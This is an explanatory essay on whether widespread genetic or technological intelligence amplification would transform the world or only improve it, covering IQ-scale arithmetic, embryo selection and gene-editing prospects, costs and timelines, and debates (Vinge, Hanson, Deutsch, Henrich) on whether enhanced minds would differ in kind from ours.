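# Whether abundant, radically smarter humans would transform the world or only improve it

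## What the question asks

Human intelligence amplification means using technology to make people smarter. Proposed methods include brain implants and gene editing in adults, but the writers who cover the subject in most detail expect large gains to come from choosing or editing the genes of embryos. No method has yet produced a large gain. The debate is about what would happen if one did and much smarter people became common. Some writers expect a change as large as the appearance of humans, while others expect familiar kinds of progress to happen faster.

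Suppose that several million people are alive who each think far better than John von Neumann did. Von Neumann, who died in 1957, put quantum theory on a rigorous mathematical footing, worked on hydrodynamics and computation for the American nuclear weapons programme, and gave his name to the architecture of the first electronic computers. His colleague Hans Bethe, a Nobel laureate in physics, took his brain as a sign that he came "from another species, an evolution beyond man", as quoted by the physicist Stephen Hsu in Nautilus. Suppose also that these new people have ordinary parents in many countries, went to different schools and want different things. *Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future*, an online essay defending enhancement, emphasises that no single entity would control such people and that they would join existing institutions.

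### Augmentation and access

An augmented human is someone whom technology has made more intelligent, whether before birth or later. In *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, an advocate of intelligence amplification who publishes as tsvibt, defines it as any method that makes a living person more intelligent or produces future people whose expected intelligence is higher than it would otherwise have been. Selecting an embryo, for example, improves a child's odds of being more intelligent but doesn't guarantee it. He calls amplification "strong" only when the gain is large, around 30 or 50 IQ points, which is enough to make an average person a genius or to put a genius among the best in the world.

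Benson-Tilsen defines intelligence as the ability to solve problems where the obstacle is thinking rather than strength, stamina or money. This includes judgement, wisdom, political charisma and empathy as well as mathematics and engineering, but not kindness, determination or conscientiousness. In practice the definition narrows to IQ, because people can hardly raise a trait they cannot measure. He concedes that IQ captures only part of the ability, and that raising the measurable part alone might distort the rest.

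Other texts use the same words differently. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, whose essay *Technological Singularity* (1993) shaped much later debate, reserved "Intelligence Amplification" for computer networks and close links between people and machines. Benson-Tilsen once used a much higher threshold for "strong". His *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* calls for many people seven standard deviations above the mean, a level he says one person in a trillion reaches.

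"Widely available" means open to anyone who wants it. Benson-Tilsen assumes open access throughout, partly because he thinks that reserving strong amplification for a chosen few, such as people of proven good character, is largely infeasible and ethically troubling. He also thinks that whoever develops a working method has a strong, though not absolute, moral duty to share it, and a political motive to do so, because the people shut out would have just cause for conflict. The most likely method gives the public a further claim to access once the expensive early stage is over, since companies already screen embryos to help parents lower their children's risk of disease. Finally, he wants to show that amplification lowers existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential), and his case counts for more if it holds under open access, which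 is harder to defend.

Access also affects who holds power. In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), Benson-Tilsen argues that a small group with sole use of an empowering technology can escape everyone else's rules, whereas general use also strengthens the majority that enforces them. Vinge warned of the first outcome when he wrote that amplifying individuals "creates a rather sinister elite". Even with open access, people would use the technology to different degrees. In a comment on *Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future*, Benson-Tilsen expects some parents to only reduce disease risks, some to add a little IQ and some to add as much as they can. The likely result is a broad continuum of ability that includes many unaugmented people.

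### The IQ scale and its upper end

An IQ score shows where a person ranks among people of the same age. A test's publisher gives it to a large sample, sets the average result at 100, and spaces the other results so that 15 points equal one standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. About two-thirds of people fall between 85 and 115, and about 2 percent score above 130.

The score therefore measures rank. Haier (2014), in *Increased intelligence is a myth (so far)*, contrasts it with inches and litres, which start from a true zero, so that 100 units are twice 50. IQ has no such zero, so "twice as intelligent" has no definite meaning on this scale. A person at 130 is not 30 percent smarter than a person at 100, and a rise from 100 to 103 is not the same as a rise from 133 to 136. *A Misuse of IQ Scores* goes further and describes the scores as ordinal "at best", meaning that they rank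 people without fixing the distances between them. Haier stresses that the scores still predict many outcomes in life and correlate with measurements of the brain.

Rank also explains why a gain of 50 points can be unremarkable in one person but enormous across a population. An average person who gained 50 points would stand at 150. The normal curve puts about one person in 2,300 at that level or above, so millions of people that able are alive today. About one person in a billion should reach 190, or roughly eight people worldwide. If everyone gained 50 points and the curve kept its shape, about one person in 260 would reach 190, or some thirty million people. A moderate shift in the average can therefore make the rarest abilities common, although universal use is an unrealistic assumption and nobody has checked the curve that far out.

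Discussions of enhancement often involve far higher figures. Millidge (2025), in *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment*, writes of engineered people with IQs "up into the 300s or higher". Hsu, in *Nautilus*, writes of about 100 standard deviations of possible improvement, or an IQ of over 1,000. No test can measure such scores, because a test publisher needs people at a given level to establish how people at that level perform. An IQ of 300 is more than 13 standard deviations above the mean. The normal curve puts about one person in 10^40 that high, and only about 10^11 people have ever lived.

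Even at much lower levels, such people are hard to find. *Extended Norms* (Raiford, Courville and colleagues, 2019) describes how the publisher of the leading Wechsler test for children raised its maximum score to 210. Of the 2,200 children in the original sample, 16 had scored 150 or higher on any of the test's composite scores. The team added 108 highly gifted children whom psychologists had found for the study, and the highest overall score among them was 162. On a normal curve, one child in 20 million would score 180 or higher.

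An older definition of IQ gives a score of 300 a meaning for children but not for adults. It divided a child's mental age by the child's real age, so a six-year-old who performed like an average nine-year-old had an IQ of 150, and one with an IQ of 300 would perform like an average 18-year-old. A participant in the forum discussion *it's not even clear what it would mean to be a 300-IQ human* points out that we still wouldn't know what the same person could do at 30. The participant adds that if brain size, energy supply and the speed of nerve signals cap human ability, IQs of 250, 300 and 10,000 may all refer to the same maximum ability.

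Others in the discussion defend extrapolation. Some parts of IQ tests measure real quantities that one can project, such as reaction time in milliseconds or the number of digits a person can repeat backwards. Test makers can also write harder problems, or allow 30 seconds for a problem that takes a very clever person half an hour. Chess ratings already cover machines that play better than any human. However, the international chess federation treats any rating gap of more than 400 points as 400, which suggests that the formula is less reliable for large gaps, even between people. The defenders are probably right that somebody could build a scale for minds beyond the present range, but it would be a new scale, and its makers would have so much freedom in setting it that, as one participant puts it, one person's 250 could be another's 600.

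For now, people arrive at the figure "IQ 300" by adding up the estimated effects of many genetic variants and converting the total into IQ points. This assumes that the effects keep adding linearly, and Millidge advises taking the result "with a grain of salt". The figure describes a person's genes and gives little indication of what that person could do.

### Degree or kind, better or worse

The question of whether augmented people would transform the world or only improve it combines two questions, because a transformation can be good or bad. The first is whether the change would be one of degree, meaning more of what already exists, or one of kind, meaning something the old state lacked altogether. The second is whether it would make the world better or worse. All four combinations appear in the literature.

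*HIA and X-risk part 1* describes millions of geniuses curing cancer and making the most entertaining films. This would be a change of degree for the better, because medicine and cinema would serve the same purposes as now, with better results. The essay also acknowledges that some people use their abilities to sell cigarettes and leaded petrol, and that more able people could do more of it, which would be a change of degree for the worse.

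Vinge's most hopeful case is a change of kind that is also for the better, in which humans become their own successors, live as long as the universe can support them, and treat those who stay unaltered with kindness. Millidge describes a change for the worse, in which society comes to depend on the decisions of its enhanced members and, if their aims conflict with everyone else's, ordinary people slowly lose their say over the future or die out.

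Some outcomes, such as a cure for ageing, are hard to classify as improvement or transformation. Benson-Tilsen lists this cure alongside one for cancer, and it might count as improvement because medicine has been lengthening lives for a long time. Yet a society whose members do not grow old would have no settled way to hand on jobs, property or power.

It also matters whether the difference in kind is in the minds or in the world they make. Vinge thinks the second depends on the first, because without minds beyond the human level he expects technical progress to yield only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". If he is right, the outcome depends on whether augmented minds are better than ours in quality, which he calls strong superhumanity. Millidge's argument implies that numbers could be enough. He argues that even if enhancement stopped at the level of the cleverest people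 who have ever lived, millions or billions of them would bring technological and economic change almost as far-reaching as he expects from superhuman AI.

### Four tests of "fundamental"

"Fundamental change" is too vague to test against evidence without specific signs to look for. Four signs cover most of what writers on both sides mean by it.

The comprehension test is whether augmented people would have ideas that present people could not follow even when taught. Hsu, in Nautilus, foresees ordinary humans "rapidly losing the ability to comprehend what is going on around them", and compares them to today's public, of whom at most a fraction of a percent understand quantum physics well. The test includes "even when taught" because universities teach quantum physics to thousands of students every year, and most people who do not understand it have never tried to learn it. That kind of ignorance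 has long been common in complex societies, but an idea that no unaugmented student could learn, however patient the teacher, would be new.

A second sign would be a rise in economic growth comparable to those that followed the farming and industrial revolutions. Those episodes were exceptional because they raised the rate of growth lastingly. The industrial revolution cut the time in which world output doubles from centuries to decades, and a change on that scale today would cut it to a few years. A burst of inventions that made everyone richer would not meet this test if growth then returned to its former pace.

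The test of institutions goes back to von Neumann. Vinge quotes the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam's account of a conversation in which von Neumann spoke of a point in history beyond which human affairs, "as we know them, could not continue". The test is whether schools, labour markets, courts and elections could go on working in a form that people today would recognise. Reform alone would not count as transformation, since institutions reform all the time. *Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future* predicts that today's institutions could continue. It argues that augmented people would find them useful and so have reason to maintain them, and that laws written to protect one group from manipulation would naturally protect others.

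The last test is a large change, in either direction, in the chance of catastrophe. A society could meet this test, unlike the others, while daily life stayed much the same. If augmented people cut the yearly risk of a war or plague that ended civilisation from one in a thousand to one in a million, no one would notice from day to day, but humanity's long-run prospects would be much better. The writers disagree about the direction of the change. Benson-Tilsen expects amplification to lower existential risk, chiefly the risk from AI, while Millidge thinks it would add a danger of its own.

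A world could meet one of these tests without meeting the others. Growth could jump even if present people could learn every new idea, and institutions could break down under competition between groups while growth stayed flat. Only the comprehension and institutions tests concern a difference in kind, while the growth and catastrophe tests concern a difference in degree so large that most people would call it fundamental anyway.

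None of the four depends on how the new minds came about, and in this they follow Vinge. He listed four routes to intelligence beyond the human level: computers that "wake up", large networks that "wake up" together with their users, links between people and machines so close that the users count as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human intellect. He forecast that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive between 2005 and 2030 based on improvements in computer hardware, which matter only to the first three routes. But he expected a break in history whichever route led there, because greater-than-human intelligence would speed up progress, including the creation of still greater intelligence.

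Vinge did think the route to greater intelligence affected the danger. He wrote that humans have evolved a habit of deadly competition, and that a mind built from scratch might be gentler. The route also affects the pace. Vinge imagined the decisive change happening within months or even days, whereas Millidge allows at least twenty years for each engineered child to grow up and start contributing. And Vinge's argument applies to augmented people only if biology can take them beyond the human range of intelligence.

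## How far enhancement could go and how many people it would reach

Researchers only partly understand the genetics that determine how far biological enhancement could raise people's ability beyond the present human range. The number of people who would exceed that range depends most on how much the technology raises ability, but also on how many people use it and how ability is distributed.

### The arithmetic of the tail

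Suppose the IQs of the world's 8 billion people are normally distributed, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. If everyone gained 30 points, the smallest gain that Benson-Tilsen calls strong, anyone who started above 160 would end above 190. The table compares that case with the present and with a world where one person in ten, regardless of ability, gains 30 points.

| IQ above | Today | Everyone gains 30 points | One in ten gains 30 points |
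|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 253,000 | 182 million | 18 million |
| 175 | 2,300 | 11 million | 1.1 million |
| 190 | 8 | 253,000 | 25,000 |

The higher the IQ threshold, the more a general gain multiplies the number of people above it. A gain of 30 points multiplies the number above 130 by 22, the number above 160 by about 700 and the number above 190 by about 32,000. The size of the gain matters more than the number of users. The group above 190 shrinks by a factor of 10 if only one person in ten uses the technology, but by a factor of 110 if everyone uses it and gains 15 points instead of 30.

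These figures depend on the normal curve holding six standard deviations out, where nobody has checked it. They also use a world mean of 100, although poor nutrition and schooling lower scores in many countries. If the world average on the same tests were 90, a general gain of 30 points would put only about 12,000 people above 190. The table also applies the same gain to every user. If gains averaged 30 points with a standard deviation of 10, and did not depend on where people started, about 3.5 million people would exceed 190. The counts could therefore be too high or too low by a factor of more than ten, but the number of people at the top rises steeply in each of these cases.

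### Embryo selection

Embryo selection relies on a polygenic score, a formula that predicts a trait from many genetic variants. Researchers build one by comparing the DNA and test results of very large numbers of people and giving each variant a small positive or negative weight. A fertility clinic fertilises a woman's eggs outside her body, takes a few cells from each embryo, reads their DNA and adds up the weights. The doctor transfers the embryo with the highest score, then the next highest if the pregnancy fails.

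The expected gain from embryo selection depends on the number of embryos, the genetic spread among them and the accuracy of the score. The best of ten random draws from a normal curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom estimated how much this could raise IQ. According to *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post on their paper, they simulated ten million couples and assumed a standard deviation of 7.5 points among one couple's embryos. The best of ten would then average about 11.5 points (1.54 times 7.5) above an embryo picked at random, which the post compares to the difference between a clerical and a professional job.

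Existing genetic scores predict IQ less well than Shulman and Bostrom assumed. Benson-Tilsen's *Methods for strong human germline engineering* assumes a correlation of 0.4 between score and IQ. The highest-scoring of ten embryos is expected to be 1.54 standard deviations above their average score, and genetic differences among full siblings are about 0.71 times as large as those in the whole population. With an IQ standard deviation of 15, the expected gain is 1.54 × 0.71 × 0.4 × 15, or about 6.5 points. Shulman and Bostrom's standard deviation of 7.5 points among embryos implies a correlation of about 0.7. In Nautilus in the mid-2010s, Hsu wrote that scores might reach about that level within ten years or so, predicting a person's IQ to within 10 points. With a correlation of 0.4, the typical error is nearly 14 points, compared with 15 from guessing 100 for everyone.

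Even 0.4 is probably too high for choosing between siblings. Parents provide both genes and a home, so a score built by comparing strangers partly measures the advantages of growing up in certain families. Embryos from one couple would grow up in the same family, so that part of the score doesn't help choose between them. Benson-Tilsen acknowledges the general problem and advises scaling his estimates down if the causal part of the correlation is lower. The table below applies the formula to different numbers of embryos. Its last column assumes, for illustration, that accuracy is halved among siblings.

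| Embryos to choose from | Gain at Shulman and Bostrom's spread of 7.5 points | Gain at a correlation of 0.4 | Gain at a correlation of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 8.7 | 4.9 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 11.5 | 6.5 | 3.3 |
| 100 | 18.8 | 10.6 | 5.3 |
| 1,000 | 24.3 | 13.8 | 6.9 |

Each additional embryo adds less than the one before. Going from 10 to 100 takes ten times as much work and adds at most 7 points. Most patients also have few embryos, which puts them at the top of the table. The independent researcher Gwern, in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, puts the median at around five per round of treatment, and some of those are lost to freezing, failed implantation or miscarriage. Using the best score available in 2016, he estimated a gain of about 3 points from choosing among ten embryos, but only 0.4 to 0.7 points after allowing for the losses in two groups of real patients.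 Scores have improved since, but he expects that simple selection will never add as much as one standard deviation.

Shulman and Bostrom reached a similar conclusion about society as a whole. They expected embryo selection alone to have "significant (but likely not drastic)" effects over fifty years, although larger effects could build up over several generations. The small effect at the top of the IQ range supports their view. If one person in ten gained 3 IQ points, the expected number of people above 190 would rise from eight to ten.

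### Screening in 2025 and 2026

Companies already sell embryo screening for intelligence. OnlySky's *How selecting for Harvard in utero could go sideways* describes an American start-up, Heliospect Genomics, that charges up to $50,000 and offers to rank as many as 100 embryos by IQ and other traits, though few couples have nearly that many. In April 2026, Mother Jones described New York subway advertisements that read "Have your best baby".

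Doctors' organisations are much more sceptical. The ethics and practice committees of the American Society for Reproductive Medicine concluded in December 2025 that polygenic embryo screening is unproven and that clinics should not use it for now, according to Noema's *Optimized Offspring*. Nucleus, one of the companies that sell it, says its product is based on validated, peer-reviewed research. The promised gains are small in any case. One embryo profile in the Noema article lists "IQ: +2 points" alongside height and eye colour, close to the table's figure for five embryos and a weak score.

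Direct evidence from children will take years to arrive. Gwern dates the first birth after selection on several polygenic scores to mid-2020, so the oldest such child is about six. For now, every estimate of the gain from selection comes from applying a score to people conceived in the ordinary way.

### Repeating selection in the laboratory

Iterated selection tries to get round the limits of a single choice by breeding several generations in the laboratory before anyone is born. EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection* credits Shulman with first describing it in its current form, in 2009. Technicians would:

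1. read the DNA of a batch of embryos and keep those with the best scores;
2. take stem cells from them and turn these into sperm and eggs, which Shulman and Bostrom thought would take six months or less;
3. combine the new sperm and eggs to make another batch of embryos;
4. repeat until the genetic changes add up to a large gain, and then transfer an embryo to a womb.

On Shulman and Bostrom's assumptions, ten rounds of picking the best embryo in ten would add 115 points if each round worked as well as the first. Actual gains would be smaller, because selection uses up genetic variation, leaving later rounds less to choose from, and because under heavy selection the highest scores are increasingly due to error. The total could still be large enough to matter. *SRG 4*, a 2014 reading-group summary of part of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, reports his view that genetic technologies might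 produce a population whose average member is smarter than anyone who has ever lived.

Iterated selection has the drawback of weakening parents' genetic link to their child. Repeated crossing within a small group causes inbreeding, and the remedy is either to start with many donors or to use much of the selection to remove harmful recessive genes. Shulman and Bostrom therefore expected the children to be less closely related to their parents and more closely related to one another. One more cross with the parents' own cells would restore some of the relatedness, but Gwern notes that it would undo most of the gain from selection.

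The main technical obstacle is making human sperm and eggs from stem cells. Millidge points out that scientists have done this in mice but not yet in people. Benson-Tilsen describes a more specific problem with the chemical marks on DNA that help control which genes are active. Sperm and eggs have different marks from other cells, and a cell with an excellent genome can still fail to grow into a healthy baby if its marks are wrong. Nobody yet knows exactly which marks a human embryo needs or how to restore them.

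Cloning shows what can go wrong. The team that cloned Dolly the sheep transferred the nuclei of 277 adult udder cells into eggs. Twenty-nine of these developed into embryos that the team could implant in ewes, and Dolly was the only lamb born. Benson-Tilsen cites research in which an average of 42 percent of cloned calves died within 150 days of birth. He opposes any attempt in humans until researchers can confirm beforehand that the epigenetic marks are correct.

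### Editing many genes

Gene editing changes DNA directly, so its gain does not depend on which gene variants the parents carry. A laboratory would grow stem cells, use an editing enzyme such as CRISPR to change chosen sites, read the DNA of the resulting cells and discard those with errors. It would repeat this until one line of cells had enough changes, then turn that line into sperm or eggs, which raises the same problem of chemical marks. Technicians could instead inject the enzyme into an embryo, which avoids having to make sperm or eggs from stem cells but gives them much less opportunity to check for mistakes and try again.

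Editing embryos also requires better genetic knowledge than choosing between them. A polygenic score often relies on a variant that has no effect itself but that people tend to inherit together with one that affects the brain. Such a variant is useful for choosing between embryos, but changing it does nothing. Gwern found in 2016 that researchers generally did not know which variants were the causes, and that the editing technique could not make more than a few different edits at once.

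Hsu estimates that about 100 extra favourable variants raise IQ by 15 points, so a 30-point gain would take roughly 200 correct edits at sites that affect intelligence. Gene editing is becoming more accurate. In June 2026, Columbia University researchers reported using base editing, which changes single letters of DNA, to edit early human embryos with far less chromosome damage than earlier CRISPR experiments had caused. According to Noema, the technique is not ready for reproductive use.

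Adults would gain less from editing. In his overview of methods, Benson-Tilsen gives two or three standard deviations as an optimistic ceiling for editing adult brains, because many of the relevant genes are no longer active, the best periods for learning have passed and many cells would not receive the edits. He is also sceptical of brain implants in the near term. Current devices make fewer than 10,000 connections, and he thinks a major effect on problem-solving would probably need over a million. The electrodes also kill more neurons than they record.

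### Is there a ceiling?

Hsu's case for very large gains starts from the small size of the known genetic effects, the largest of which was less than one IQ point when he wrote. If a handful of genes controlled intelligence, each would shift IQ by about 15 points and researchers would have found them easily. He concludes that thousands of variants must contribute, and roughly estimates 10,000.

Coin tosses illustrate how Hsu arrives at 100 standard deviations. Ten thousand fair coins land heads about 5,000 times, with a standard deviation of 50. Ten thousand heads would be 5,000 more than the average, or 100 standard deviations. Similarly, a person with the favourable version of every variant would be about 100 standard deviations above the mean, although nobody comes close by chance. Hsu maintains that such a person's ability would far exceed that of anyone who has ever lived, but he does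 not insist on the IQ figure.

The calculation assumes that each variant adds the same amount whatever other variants a person has. Hsu's preprint *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* (2014) treats this as approximately true. In the *SRG 4* discussion, one participant objected that a variant's effect depends on which others are present, and another replied that adding up separate effects already accounts for most of the inherited variation in such traits. Both can be right, because a model that fits ordinary people averages over ordinary combinations of genes. Someone with thousands of extra favourable variants would have a combination that has never existed, so the model's good fit to ordinary people is weak evidence about that person.

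Millidge points out that however many people researchers study, only a few will be at the extreme, so nobody can reliably model what happens there. He compares this to the situation of AI developers, who cannot tell in advance what abilities a much larger system will have.

Evolution gives another reason for caution. Benson-Tilsen discusses Algernon's law, named after the mouse in Daniel Keyes's story about an operation that raises intelligence. According to this principle, if evolution could easily have made people smarter and did not, the change probably had a drawback, such as illness or a greater need for food. He also lists ways around the law. Some drawbacks have become trivial, since food is now plentiful in much of the world. People may value intelligence even where it does not increase their number of descendants. And deliberate selection can remove harmful mutations faster than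 nature does. Gwern adds evidence that genetic variants linked to higher intelligence tend to go with a lower risk of disease. However, that evidence comes from differences among ordinary people, and the pattern may not hold for more extreme combinations of variants.

The size of the brain may physically limit enhancement. Long-distance wiring takes up about half of the human brain, compared with about a tenth of a rodent's, and uses a lot of energy. A brain with more connections would need more efficient tissue or more space, which the skull restricts. Nobody knows how much improvement is possible within that space.

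These doubts grow with distance from the present human range. An average person who gained 30 or 50 points would be at a level that millions of healthy people have already reached. There is no similar evidence about people ten standard deviations above the mean. Benson-Tilsen, who wants many people to reach seven standard deviations, warns that aiming for nine is "potentially quite dangerous" and should wait for further study or not happen at all. Hsu's argument gives good reason to think that the biological maximum is above present genius, but it cannot show how far above.

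### Who would use it

Public opinion on reproductive technology has shifted quickly before. *Genetic Interventions*, a set of slides by Bostrom, cites surveys in which 18 percent of Americans were willing to use in vitro fertilisation for infertility in 1969 and 53 percent in 1978, after the first child conceived that way was born. Enhancement starts with less support than treatment. In 2004, 68 percent approved of embryo selection to avoid a fatal childhood disease, but only 28 percent approved of it for strength or intelligence.

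The inconvenience of enhancement may limit its use as much as public opinion does. Gwern doubts that embryo selection through ordinary fertility treatment could ever reach more than about 10 percent of the American population, because collecting eggs is painful, slow and expensive. Making eggs from skin cells would remove that step and give couples hundreds of embryos to choose from. Ancestry also limits the benefit, because a polygenic score is less accurate for populations unlike the one used to build it. Benson-Tilsen accepts that offering everyone the full benefit will take more data.

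### Cost and time

Millidge roughly estimates the cost of large-scale enhancement. He assumes $100,000 per enhanced person, about the current price of in vitro fertilisation with a surrogate mother. At that price, a trillion dollars a year, which he compares to spending on AI data centres, would pay for about 10 million births a year, roughly as many as in China. Enhanced people could later put some of their earnings into further births. Without that extra money, it would take eighty years to produce 800 million enhanced people, a tenth of today's world population.

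The effect of those births depends heavily on the size of the gain. If the gain averaged 30 points, about 300 of each year's 10 million children would have IQs above 190. If it averaged 50 points, about 38,000 would. Half would exceed 190 if the children's average were six standard deviations above today's mean (an IQ of 190), the level at which Benson-Tilsen expects a significantly better outlook for humanity.

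$100,000 is probably too low for the early years. Millidge himself says that producing one such person might require screening thousands or even millions of embryos. Gwern estimated in 2016 that screening each additional embryo would cost $200, and at that rate screening a thousand would cost $200,000. Cheaper sequencing would lower the cost. A laboratory could also spread it by producing many children from one selected line, but those children would be closely related.

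Benson-Tilsen also estimates very roughly $100,000, but his figure covers creating a cell with the desired genome. He thinks this could take a few months once a key laboratory technique exists, and he expects a gain of about 50 points. The pregnancy would cost extra, so adding his figure to Millidge's gives about $200,000 a child. At that price, a trillion dollars would pay for 5 million births a year instead of 10 million.

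Their time estimates differ less than they seem to. Millidge allows 15 to 30 years before anyone can use the technology on a large scale. His plan needs human eggs and sperm made from stem cells, as well as artificial wombs, and as far as he knows nobody has yet grown any animal in one from fertilisation to birth. He adds at least 20 years for the children to grow up and a few more for their work to take effect, for a total of 40 to 50 years. Benson-Tilsen describes methods that he considers plausibly feasible within two decades. He thinks one shortcut, editing the cells that produce sperm, might plausibly work within a couple of years, though it would have half the power because it changes only the father's contribution.

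Benson-Tilsen's two decades cover only the time to develop a working method, while Millidge's 40 to 50 years also include the time for enhanced children to grow up and change the world. If the first strongly enhanced children were born in 2045, they would turn 20 in 2065, about when Millidge's range begins. Even if 10 million such children were born every year from 2045, there would be about 200 million of them in 2065, nearly all under 20.

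## Whether such minds would differ in kind from ours

Vinge expected any intelligence well above the human level to have ideas that present-day humans could not follow even when taught. He supported this mainly by comparing people with animals.

### The argument from animals

Spelled out, the argument has three premises:

1. Humans differ from other animals in kind. A chimpanzee cannot learn what a mortgage is, however long anyone spends teaching it.
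2. A modest biological change produced this difference. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees parted roughly six or seven million years ago, a short time in evolution, and the two brains still have the same main parts.
3. Another modest change could produce another difference in kind, which would put today's humans in the chimpanzee's position.

Vinge expected minds that could test solutions in their heads much faster than we can to differ from us as radically as we differ from the lower animals. He traced our own difference from animals to how we solve problems. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection, which tests each solution by whether the animals that have it survive. People can test solutions in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster.

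Vinge used the term "weak superhumanity" for a human-level mind that runs faster, and "strong superhumanity" for a mind that surpasses ours as ours surpasses a dog's. Speed alone could make a mind formidable. He imagined a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the guards, and so has about a year to plan an escape in half a minute of their time. But he also imagined a dog's mind running at very high speed, and asked whether a thousand years of that life would "add up to any human insight". Presumably it would not. He admitted that it is hard to say precisely what strong superhumanity would be like.

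Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. Bostrom estimates that one running at ten thousand times human speed could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing group or system across many general fields. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter.

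To clarify "quality", Bostrom points to people who lack a particular ability. Someone with congenital amusia cannot recognise or hum a simple tune, yet thinks normally in most other respects. Human thought therefore depends on specialised abilities as well as general capacity, and humanity as a whole might lack abilities that nobody has noticed are missing. The example is a good one, but a person with amusia can still read a score, study acoustics and learn why a chord sounds tense to others. They lack the experience of music and an ease with it, which is a smaller loss than the chimpanzee's.

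The example of a dog's mind running at high speed is weak evidence for a similar reason. It shows that speed cannot make up for a missing ability, but not that people are missing one.

### A threshold people may already have crossed

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson collected comments on Vinge's essay. His own comment disputed the idea that superhumans would be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish. Goldfish do not understand people, he argued, mainly because they cannot think abstractly. Theories of language, logic and computation distinguish systems that can express a very wide range of claims from systems that can express only a few. Our ancestors joined the first group when they acquired general language. Hanson argued that a mind with this ability can learn about other minds, including more capable ones, much as people learn about anything else.

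Hanson accepts that people differ from animals in kind, but he sees the difference as a threshold that a species crosses once. In his view, there may be no other such threshold ahead.

Damien Sullivan, another participant, made the same point with computers. A Pentium chip was far faster than the 8086 chip of the late 1970s, but with enough time and memory the older chip could run the same programs. A wristwatch could not, because it does only what its maker built it to do. Sullivan thought people are like the computers, because they can follow any instructions step by step. A mind that differed from ours in kind would have to surpass us the way a computer surpasses a watch, and he saw no evidence that anything could. A strong result supports his view. In 1936 Alan Turing described a single machine that can carry out any calculation that any machine of its type can. No machine built since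 can do a calculation that Turing's cannot, and even quantum computers only do some of the same calculations faster.

The physicist David Deutsch extended this idea from calculation to explanation in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He argues that small changes can make a limited system universal. Roman numerals need new symbols as numbers grow, whereas ten digits whose values depend on their position can express every whole number. In his view, people made a similar jump and became "universal explainers", able to understand anything that any mind can understand, so another mind could surpass ours only in speed and memory, and machines can give us more of both. To Deutsch, believing that some things are permanently beyond human understanding is equivalent to believing in the supernatural.

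His version is the most damaging to the argument from animals because it explains the fact on which that argument relies. A modest biological change could have had an enormous effect if it completed a universal system. But a system that is already universal, like numerals that can express every number, cannot gain universality again.

The argument is weakest where it moves from calculating to understanding. A clerk can work through a program by hand without error and without knowing what it does. Turing's result guarantees only that people can carry out the steps. Deutsch's claim about explanation is a conjecture, and he accepts that nobody yet knows how people create explanations.

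### What fits into one lifetime

Even if people can understand everything in principle, they may not live long enough or remember enough to do it. A clerk who performed one arithmetical step per second, eight hours a day, 250 days a year for fifty years would complete 360 million steps. A laptop that performs a billion steps per second would finish them in under half a second, and the clerk would need ten thousand careers to match an hour of its work.

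Sullivan conceded that some ideas might have too many parts for us to hold in memory at once. This has some support in mathematics, where any reasonably strong formal system has short theorems whose proofs are all too long for a person to read. Greater memory and speed would bring some of these proofs within reach.

People work around the limits of memory by writing things down and sharing work among specialists. As Hanson pointed out, groups already understand systems that no single member does. People also compress what they learn, so that a fluent reader sees a word where a beginner sees five letters. Good compression has turned problems that once defeated the best mathematicians into school lessons. Nobody knows whether every important idea can be compressed enough to fit in human memory.

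In his reply, Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. He still felt intuitively that superhumans would be unknowable, but he was prepared to defend a milder claim, that their existence would bring progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He had also come to find a tamer kind of superhumanity more plausible, in which the self-aware part of the mind might be no deeper than a person's while unconscious processes coordinated vast amounts of information. Such a mind would look from the outside like a human with extraordinarily good intuition.

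One human case somewhat like this is the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, who died in 1920 and left notebooks containing more than three thousand results, mostly without proofs. Bruce Berndt and other mathematicians spent about twenty years proving or checking them, and finished in the 1990s. How Ramanujan found the results remains obscure, but trained people can follow them. If augmented people resembled him, their ideas would still reach everyone else, though late and often through the work of others.

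The milder claim also allows for prediction. Hal Finney, a programmer who joined the 1998 discussion, observed that butterflies know nothing of human society but correctly treat people as large animals to avoid. Similarly, people might foresee what smarter beings would compete for, or which threats they would resist, without following their reasoning. That would be enough for some practical purposes, but hardly enough for people to share in governing a society.

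### What separates people from chimpanzees

Brain size is one measure that counts against the premise that a modest biological change made us human. *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, an essay on Scott Alexander's blog Slate Star Codex, gives a range of 275 to 500 cubic centimetres for chimpanzee brains and 1,050 to 1,500 for a sample of 46 men. The smallest human brain in the sample was more than twice the size of the largest chimpanzee brain.

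Brain size may still explain less of the gap than it seems to. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich attributes most human achievement to cumulative culture, meaning knowledge that each generation inherits, adds to and passes on. He draws on a 2007 experiment by Esther Herrmann and colleagues, who gave the same tests to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. On problems about space, quantity and cause, the children did about as well as the chimpanzees. On social tasks, such as copying a solution someone had just demonstrated, the children got about three-quarters right and the apes about a third. Young children have had little time to absorb their culture, so the experiment comes close to comparing untaught minds, and the children's clearest advantage was in learning from others.

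Henrich also describes what happens to intelligent adults who lack the right culture. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of supplies in the Australian interior, where the Yandruwandha people lived well. They ate nardoo, a fern the Yandruwandha also ate, but did not use the Yandruwandha method of preparing it, which removes a substance that destroys vitamin B1. They grew weaker while eating their fill, and died. They had normal human brains and a strong motive to solve the problem, but the solution had taken generations to develop.

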